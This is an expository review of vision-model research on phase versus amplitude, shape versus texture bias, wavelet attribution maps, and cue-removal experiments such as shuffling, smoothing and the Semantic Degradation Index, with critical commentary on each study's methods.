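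The proposed explanation is that strong frequencies contribute more to the loss. The term with α⁴ is multiplied by λ², where λ is the variance of the data at the altered frequency. If λ grows like √N, the useful part of the loss is about 1/N instead of 1/N², and the number of examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to N. In a simulation, the neuron first aligned with all the strong frequencies and then dropped the ones that did not help. The N³ result is a theorem, but the faster rate is still a conjecture because the derivation does not cover the effect of random fluctuations during training.

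The evidence for the order of learning is also narrower than the evidence for the speed-up. The phase-swapping test that revealed the order used a small network and two textures, and the ResNet experiments tested only how flat and natural spectra affect the speed of learning. These experiments don't show whether a large network trained on photographs of objects goes through a stage of using only amplitudes.

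### Swapping phases inside a network

Oppenheim and Lim's hybrids looked like the photograph that had supplied the phases. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, carried out the same exchange inside trained networks. The experiment runs two images of different classes, A and B, through a network as far as a chosen layer. Each number h in that layer has a magnitude, which is its size, and something like a phase. The hybrid combines the two:

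h(hybrid) = |h(A)| × phase of h(B)

The remaining layers then process the hybrid, and the experimenter records whether the network predicts A's class, B's class or another. The phase of a complex number is an angle, but an ordinary number can only be positive or negative, so its "phase" is its sign. Another variant, closer to the original experiment, applies a Fourier transform to a layer's activity across the image and exchanges the phases of the resulting waves.

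Yıldırım tested 4,976 hybrids in each of four networks. There were 100 possible classes, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Network | Type | Answers that follow B, by the last block | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 91% | from the first block |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 88% | in the last few blocks |
| PRISM2D | complex-valued, mixes information by Fourier transform | 76% | in early and middle layers |
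| GFNet | ordinary numbers, filters by Fourier transform | 75% | in early and middle layers |

Late in the network, the correlation between the magnitudes of different images stayed near 0.6, so the hybrid was not simply a copy of B, as it would be if every image had nearly the same magnitudes. In PRISM2D and GFNet, replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch of images left accuracy close to its usual 78%, while randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%. Yıldırım also replaced B with a third image, C, while keeping A's magnitudes. At one late layer of PRISM2D, the network then predicted C's class in 84% of cases and B's in 3%.

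ResNet-50 showed the same effect when signs were exchanged just before the ReLU that ends each block, which produced the 88% in the table. Exchanging signs between blocks did nothing, because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves no minus signs to exchange. The network's last step before classification averages each channel over the whole image. Exchanging only those averages, just before this step, transferred the class in 93% of cases. Earlier in the network, near the second block, the class followed the Fourier phases of the activity about 70% of the time, so the information seems to move from spatial patterns into channel averages.

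Yıldırım concludes that convolutional networks and transformers end up with the same kind of code but differ in how early they form it and where it can be found. Yıldırım proposes that these differences explain why convolutional networks tend to favour texture more than transformers do.

The arithmetic of the exchange weakens that conclusion. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The paper's appendix shows that the similarity between the hybrid and B equals the similarity between the magnitudes of A and B, which cannot be negative. For two unrelated lists of normally distributed numbers, it is 2/π, or about 0.64, while the similarity between the hybrid and A is about zero. A final layer that classifies by direction would therefore tend to classify the hybrid as B even if the network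 did not rely especially on signs. Yıldırım, who measured similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 with B, replies that the evidence is the changed answers, not the geometry, and leaves a stricter control to future work. But we would expect this geometry to change the answers.

The sign of a number inside a network also differs from the phase of a wave in the picture. Exchanging signs before a ReLU mostly changes which units are active afterwards, and a unit that responds to fur can be active or inactive as easily as one that responds to an outline. Yıldırım acknowledges that the link between signs and texture or shape is only a loose analogy.

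A control that swapped phases between the original pictures is more informative about image cues. PRISM2D and GFNet predicted the class of the picture that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time, although people usually recognise that picture. This does not show that the networks classify by amplitude, since they may have predicted neither picture's class.

### Maps of frequency and scale

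A heat map over pixels has no natural place for a cue of this kind. Strengthening one wave changes nearly every pixel slightly, so its influence is spread across the whole picture. In the notation used earlier, where z is the network's score for a class, the effect of a small change in one amplitude is

∂z/∂A(u, v) = Σ ∂z/∂I(x, y) · cos(2π(ux + vy) + φ(u, v))

with the sum taken over all pixels. The terms ∂z/∂I are the sensitivities from which the simplest heat maps are made. They do contain the answer, but it lies in how positive and negative values alternate across the picture, and those heat maps show only absolute values.

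One alternative is to display the frequencies themselves, as the maps of the most important 5% do, but such a map has no information about location in the picture. It could show that a classifier of the Corel animal photographs uses fine detail, but not that the useful detail is mostly in the upper half of the picture.

Wavelets keep some information about both frequency and position. A wavelet is a short ripple that covers only a small area, and a wavelet transform describes a picture as a sum of ripples at different positions, orientations and scales, with the size doubling from one scale to the next. The picture can be rebuilt exactly from the strengths of the ripples, so a program can calculate how sensitive the network's score is to each strength, just as it can for each pixel. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) uses these sensitivities in an attribution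 method. The more accurate version of the method starts from a baseline, typically a blank image, and gradually brings the ripples up to full strength. It averages the network's sensitivity to each ripple along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the ripple's strength.

In one example, a photograph of an elephant, the map marks the trunk and ears, as an ordinary heat map might. It also separates the fine texture of the skin, the contours at intermediate scales and the coarse edges, all of which contribute to the classification. Fine detail in the background contributes little to it.

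*Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies an earlier wavelet method to a network that detects solar panels in aerial photographs. In one image, the resulting map highlights both a panel and a swimming pool. The panel matters at three scales, but the pool matters only at the scale of four to eight pixels, which suggests that something of that size in the pool resembles part of a panel. A pixel map could have highlighted the pool, but it would not have shown the scale. Confirming the resemblance would still require an intervention, such as removing detail of that size from the pool.

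Kasmi and colleagues tested their wavelet maps by deleting the highest-scoring features first and tracking the network's confidence, then by adding the features to an empty image in the same order. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their maps had a deletion score of 0.05, where lower is better, compared with 0.30 for Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method. Their insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.45, compared with 0.36 for Grad-CAM. The wavelet maps scored better on both tests, but the comparison is not quite fair if each method deletes its own kind of feature, because removing one coarse wavelet component alters a much larger area than removing one pixel.

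They also added up the scores at each scale for several ResNets. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than did networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to cause errors. Filtering experiments had already found this difference, so the maps agree with independent evidence. But neither test used a network with a planted frequency cue, so the tests do not show how often the method would miss such a cue or report one that the network does not use.

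Fine scale is also easy to mistake for texture. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), which introduced the earlier method, presents it as a way to see whether a model relies more on textures or on shapes. But an ear's crisp outline and the wrinkled skin inside it both produce strong fine-scale ripples, so a high score at that scale could come from either. Scrambling the phases of the fine detail alone would help tell them apart, because it would break up the outline without changing the overall amount of fine detail.

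## Cat shape, elephant skin: the cue-conflict experiment

Filtering out frequencies cannot separate shape from texture, because outlines and surfaces both contain fine detail. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead combined conflicting shape and texture in one image. They gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant and recorded whether people and networks called it a cat or an elephant.

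Many researchers then believed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, partly because visualisations of the networks' units often showed object parts. Other results suggested that networks rely on texture. They could classify pictures with scrambled shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which have outlines and hardly any surface detail.

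Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they were pictures filled with copies of the object, such as a wall of bottles, which counts as a texture because it looks much the same everywhere. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

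The networks did much worse than people at recognizing objects reduced to black silhouettes or line drawings. They might have ignored shape, or they might have struggled because the pictures looked nothing like the photographs they had learned from. The researchers therefore wanted images with natural-looking detail in which shape and texture disagreed.

They made them by style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two pictures. The program records the network's activity for the object picture. For the texture picture it records only how strongly each pair of channels, i and j, is active in the same places:

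G(i, j) = Σ F(i, p) · F(j, p)

Here F(i, p) is the activity of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. G captures which features occur together but, somewhat like the amplitude spectrum, discards where they occur. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the activity it produces resembles that of the object picture and its G resembles that of the texture.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The researchers made 1,280, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these, the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 images whose shape and texture conflicted.

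Ten people saw the images for 300 milliseconds each (the paper's appendix gives 200), followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were given neutral instructions to "click on the object category that you see", and there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

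The result is a single number for each observer:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias, which excludes answers that match neither cue, was 95.9% for people and far lower for the networks: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top three answers for the cat with elephant skin were "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%, then a lemur and a black swan.

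In a control experiment, the researchers instead created the conflict by cutting object silhouettes out of texture images. People still favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than before. The researchers found this control hard to interpret because a silhouette filled with bottles does not cleanly separate shape from texture. Still, it was an early sign that how strongly networks favour texture depends on how the images are made.

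### Training on paintings

If texture is enough to classify most photographs, a network can do well in training without learning much about shape. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The objects keep most of their shape, but their textures no longer indicate the class. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

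A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The same architecture can therefore favour either cue, depending on its training data. The new network was also more robust to most distortions, including phase noise, although it was more sensitive to blur.

The network trained on stylized pictures also recognised ordinary photographs well. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 82.6% of them, while a network trained on photographs did this for only 16.4% of stylized pictures. The difference is less striking because the first network had already learned from ordinary ImageNet before it was trained on stylized pictures.

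To check that the paintings had removed the texture cue, they used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose units each take input from only a small square of the image. A BagNet can recognise a patch of fur but cannot learn how distant parts of an animal fit together. The table shows how often the correct class was among the top five predictions.

| Network | Largest area a unit can see | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylized pictures |
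|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not restricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Patches only nine pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, are enough for 70% accuracy on photographs, so local detail is an available cue for most of ImageNet. Stylizing the pictures destroys much of that information, but not all of it. BagNet-33, which uses patches 33 pixels wide, still reached almost 49% on stylized pictures, perhaps because a patch of that size can contain a distinctive piece of outline. A network could therefore learn a good deal from Stylized-ImageNet without using whole shapes.

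### Where the preference comes from

Texture does not seem inherently easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The fairest of their three tests used Navon figures, in which a large letter (the shape) is made up of small copies of another letter (the texture), such as a big H made of little S's. Both tasks use the same alphabet, so neither is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

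The researchers then looked for causes in the way people usually train networks on ImageNet. One is random cropping. At each step the network sees a randomly chosen part of the picture, which may cover as little as 8% of it and show a dog's coat but not the dog. When they always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise also raised it, and combining the changes raised it further. In the table below, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

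| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent distortion | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
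| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network's shape answers more than tripled, so its shape bias did not rise only because it gave fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on sketches also rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture had helped it classify them.

ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and Hermann and colleagues point out that a network may need texture to tell similarly shaped breeds apart. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50, another convolutional network, with a version whose filters spread over a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. The modified network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches, but its accuracy on dog breeds dropped from 71.5% to 45.0%. Texture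 is hardly a shortcut cue in this task, because markings such as a Dalmatian's spots are part of what defines a breed.

A network that classifies images by texture may still hold information about shape. Hermann and colleagues recovered more shape information from the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks than the networks' classifications reflected.

### What the ratio hides

Two networks with the same shape bias can differ greatly in how often they recognise the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising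 shapes.

The choice of permitted labels also matters. Suppose a network's best guess for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If the scoring excludes rabbits, the network's answer becomes "cat", and it gets credit for a cue it may barely have recognised. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture when every label was allowed. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with every label allowed and 40% with restricted labels. But dropping the restriction would make the networks harder to compare with the people in the original experiment, who also had only 16 categories to choose from.

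A more serious concern is that people often cannot tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42% of the time. The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far people agree with each other:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

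Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

This makes the 95.9% for people harder to interpret. The original observers recognised nearly all the texture images before style transfer, but many of the textures may have become unrecognisable once applied to another object. If so, people sometimes chose the shape only because they couldn't recognise the texture. Other images have the opposite problem, such as one of a keyboard covered in elephant skin, in which the keyboard is practically invisible.

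Kim and colleagues therefore built REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that presents each cue separately. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images in each class. For a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and shuffles them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

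The scoring uses all of ImageNet's labels and gives partial credit when the correct label is not ranked first. An image scores 1/r if the network ranks the correct label r-th, so second place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The average over all shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, S, and the average over all texture images is its texture sensitivity, T. Shape preference is S/(S + T), but the researchers also report S and T separately.

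By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no preference between shape and texture. Its texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. The two benchmarks also give different results for training that makes networks resist adversarial attacks. This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images more than methods designed to promote shape did, but on REFINED-BIAS it didn't increase sensitivity to either shape or texture.

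The clearest case for reporting shape and texture sensitivity separately comes from networks whose numbers researchers stored with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell and their shape bias on the conflict images rose, but their sensitivity to both cues fell on REFINED-BIAS. Across networks with the same architecture but different training, higher accuracy went with greater sensitivity to both cues, so greater sensitivity to one need not mean less sensitivity to the other.

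REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. It compares recognition of hourglasses by outline with recognition of strawberries by surface, and the results became mixed when the researchers used less distinctive classes. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each training method. Three networks trained to favour shape showed no significant increase in shape bias on the conflict images. The researchers count this against the older test, but with only three networks, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance. Most importantly, the cues in REFINED-BIAS never conflict. Kim and colleagues consider this a sounder basis for measuring preference, but the benchmark measures how well a network can use each cue alone, which may not predict which one it will follow when they conflict.

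### The same pieces in a different order

Style transfer changes the texture of the whole picture, including the background, so a conflict image contains a lot of texture that is not on the object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on conflict images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias rose substantially across a broad range of networks. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the increase from training on stylized images, measured on the original test. The networks were unchanged, but masking had removed some of the competing texture and perhaps made the outline easier to see.

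Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a network could not pass just by ignoring texture. They used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They generated the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that produces a picture by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model calculates a correction that makes the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces of the picture and calculates a second correction that makes the new arrangement look more like an elephant. It puts the elephant correction back into the original order and adds it to the wolf correction. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

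There are 72 pairs, covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals correct / all pairs

Guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A classifier that recognised the pieces but ignored their order would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Local clues at the joins between pieces do not seem to be enough to solve the task, since BagNets, whose patches can straddle the joins, solved only between one and four of the 72 pairs.

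ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while one of the same size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, trained to match pictures with captions (SigLIP), scored 78%. The best networks scored nearly as high as people. Training on stylized images, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on this score, and neither did adversarial training.

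Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score was also the better predictor of how much networks rely on phase when two photographs exchange phases, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for shape bias.

An intervention inside one network supports the view that the test measures how distant parts fit together. Transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Doshi and colleagues blocked attention between patches more than one or two apart in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score. Blocking only the attention between nearby patches made little difference.

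The anagrams cover only nine animals, and a single diffusion model produced the images. But Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, reached a similar conclusion with quite different images, in which the elements of a natural scene are arranged to form a hidden object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of these images. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images named it in 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the cue-conflict test.

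Lu and colleagues had more success by imitating how human sight develops. At the start of training, their networks saw blurred pictures with little colour and only the strongest frequencies, and the pictures gradually improved to match the vision of a 25-year-old. One ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A version trained on ImageNet recognised 36% of the hidden shapes. Removing weak frequencies had the largest effect. In a more moderate version of the training, this step alone raised shape bias to 73%, compared with 41% for blurring alone.

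### Transformers, language models and prompts

Transformers as a group favour shape more than the convolutional networks in the original experiment, but how strongly they favour it depends heavily on their training. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* examined 25 transformers, including the recent DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

For many of the networks, probes that read their activity reached high accuracy on both natural and texturized images, which the 2026 paper takes as evidence that the networks use shape. As with any probe, this is more direct evidence that the networks contain shape information than that they use it. Training objectives also matter. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding a vision network with language during training shifted its answers on conflict images towards shape. The category-by-category results in *Not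 Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also show large differences between objects that averages hide.

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so researchers can ask them for one cue or the other. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the original conflict images, with a multiple-choice list of the 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50's and well below people's. Many of them use a version of the same image encoder, CLIP, which has a shape bias of about 60% when it classifies by itself.

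The researchers then changed the prompt. Asking a model to identify the texture usually shifted its answers more than asking for the shape, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape. The researchers also used a language model to write new prompts and repeatedly improve them based on their scores. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. This range is probably somewhat wider than it would be on new images, since the search used the same images as the test, but Gavrikov and colleagues present it only as proof that such prompts exist.

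Instructions do not fully steer people either. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but their shape bias fell only to about 70%. Some of them may have been unable to follow the instruction, since people recognise the textures in these images poorly.

Prompts had a weaker effect when the conflict was between frequencies. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse components of one picture with the fine components of another. With a neutral prompt, 52% of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's answers that matched either picture followed the coarse components. The best prompts they found only lowered this to 49% or raised it to 55%.

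A vision-language model with a moderate or high shape bias may still fail to find a shape in an unfamiliar form. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21% on the hidden objects, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%, even though the prompts told the models to look for a shape. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Preference under conflict

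Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their experiment that ImageNet-trained networks tend to classify objects by local texture instead of global shape. The experiment doesn't establish this for ordinary photographs. In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a network that would follow the fur in a conflict may be using both. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues instead of putting them in conflict.

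The narrower finding has held up well. Geirhos and colleagues saw the same preference for texture in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on a different set of photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and found a shape bias of 19.5%, close to the original 22.1%. The percentage depends on the labels, the background and how recognisable each cue is. But when style transfer puts one object's texture on another's shape, these networks usually name the texture, while people usually name the shape.

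## Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks depend on shape, texture and colour by weakening one cue at a time and recording the remaining accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape (the shapes of an object's parts) and are not inherently biased towards texture. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues used the same general method with different image operations and found stronger reliance on texture.

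Burgert and colleagues also object that the transferred textures in the cue-conflict experiment bring colours and pieces of outline with them. Participants in that experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. In the new experiment, participants chose from written category names and could also click "not clear".

### Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale

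The test set had 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. Nearly all were the ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Burgert and colleagues made four altered versions of each photograph:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which are about 75 pixels wide.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
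- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter. It averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of noise. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen it intact. The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the intact ones.

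| Observer | 75-pixel squares shuffled | 37-pixel squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

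The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and nearly three quarters when the small (37-pixel) squares were shuffled. People also found the small squares hardest, though they did much better. But shuffling the large squares reduced this network's accuracy slightly less than smoothing the texture did. The argument that texture isn't the main cue therefore depends on the small-square result and on the assumption that shuffling those squares removes shape.

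Photographs that a network classifies confidently probably contain several good cues, so they may also make the network look less dependent on any one of them. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was only 62% when texture was smoothed away and 24% when the small squares were shuffled. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes. It did unusually little harm to accuracy on classes such as zebras, spider's webs, stone walls and guacamole, which can often be identified from a small piece of surface.

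Shuffling also creates seams that ordinary photographs don't have. As a control, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the retained accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The seams may explain a good part of the drop, but clearly not all of it. The control is imperfect because the added lines interrupt some of the object's contours.

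The researchers credit modern training with making networks less dependent on local shape, but they caution that some networks may have been trained on similar distortions. The settings they list are consistent with this concern. Eight of their twelve networks were trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and so also creates seams. All eight kept at least 44% of their accuracy when the small squares were shuffled, while the other four kept at most 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that CutMix is the cause. Still, a network may do well on shuffled pictures because it was trained on pictures with seams, rather than because it uses a wider range of cues.

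### Everyday, medical and satellite images

The cue-conflict test needs objects with recognisable outlines and surfaces, but smoothing or shuffling works on any image. Burgert and colleagues used this to compare ResNet-50s trained on fifteen collections: five of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of land seen from above. Since the collections have different numbers of classes, they adjusted for guessing:

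retained accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on intact images − chance)

A score of 0 means that the network is guessing, and 1 means that the alteration did no harm.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Removing colour badly harmed the performance of most of the medical networks, which is plausible for stained tissue, blood cells and skin. The exception was a network for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing did moderate harm on tissue and blood cells but little on retinas and skin lesions.

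Smoothing substantially reduced accuracy in all five collections of satellite and aerial images, and greyscale also reduced it noticeably. Shuffling affected accuracy less than it did for everyday photographs. A field or a housing estate has a characteristic pattern but no particular outline, so texture is much of what the label means here and hardly a shortcut cue.

Pretraining also affected how much the networks relied on each cue. The medical and satellite networks in this comparison had been trained only on their own collections. When the researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet instead, the satellite networks became up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, and somewhat more sensitive to the loss of shape. Everyday networks without ImageNet training were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than those with it. Architecture alone therefore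 does not determine how much a trained network relies on a cue.

Some of the medical results are less reliable because the networks were inaccurate to start with. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 44% for the retina network and 54% for the skin-lesion network, so there was little accuracy to lose. Greyscale conversion also removes colour from the whole picture, so it cannot show whether a network used the colour of the lesion or of something next to it, such as a calibration patch.

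### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues reply that a drop in accuracy also reflects how much useful information the operation destroyed. If shuffling destroys more than smoothing, it will cause a larger drop even in a network that relies equally on both cues.

Burgert and colleagues checked that each operation affected the intended cue. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of energy in high frequencies, and shape by comparing edges and brightness gradients at the same positions before and after the operation. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left 18% of the shape. The two percentages are not on a common scale. Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores, although the object is as recognisable as before.

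They therefore built a scale that they could apply to every operation, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart, without using any of the networks under test. The calculation has three steps:

1. A program shrinks each picture to 128 × 128 pixels and describes it by the strengths of wavelets (short ripples) in each colour channel. It does this for the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths.
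2. Using only the intact pictures, the program finds up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Every picture becomes a point in this space.
3. The program places the altered pictures in the same space and measures how far the categories still stand apart.

If z is the point for one picture, m(k) the average point of category k, n(k) the number of pictures in it and m the average of all pictures, then

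B = Σ n(k) · |m(k) − m|²

W = Σ |z − m(k)|², summed over all pictures, each compared with its own category's average

J = B / W

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(intact)

B is large when the categories are far apart, and W is large when the pictures within a category are scattered. If J is 4 for the intact pictures and 1 after blurring, the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the operation has not made the categories harder to separate.

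Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations. For texture they used Gaussian blur, which averages all nearby pixels whatever their colour. For shape they used grid distortion, which bends the picture without leaving seams. They applied both at many strengths to 800 photographs chosen in the same way as those of Burgert and colleagues, and compared retained accuracy at strengths with similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion.

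### What is left of the disagreement

The natural reading is that equal damage reverses the earlier result. But the order had mostly reversed before any matching. In a pilot test with one strength of each operation, the networks retained these shares of their accuracy:

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
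| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

Four of the five networks already lost more from blur before the matching, and EfficientNet did so only after it. The change of operations may therefore explain much of the reversal. In the earlier study, a ResNet-50 retained 28% after shuffling and 80% after smoothing, compared with 72% after distortion and 64% after blur here. Training and scoring may differ between the studies, but the gap between the two shape operations, shuffling and distortion, is much larger than the gap between smoothing and blur. A more direct test of the objection would compute the SDI for the shuffled and bilaterally filtered pictures and compare the networks at matched SDI values.

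Neither pair of operations isolates its cue. The next table gives the texture and shape scores, each averaged over its two measures, on a scale where an intact picture scores 1.

| Operation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Grid distortion | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, so part of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from damage to shape. The bilateral filter preserves outlines but leaves half of the texture, so a network may lose little accuracy because it can still use that half.

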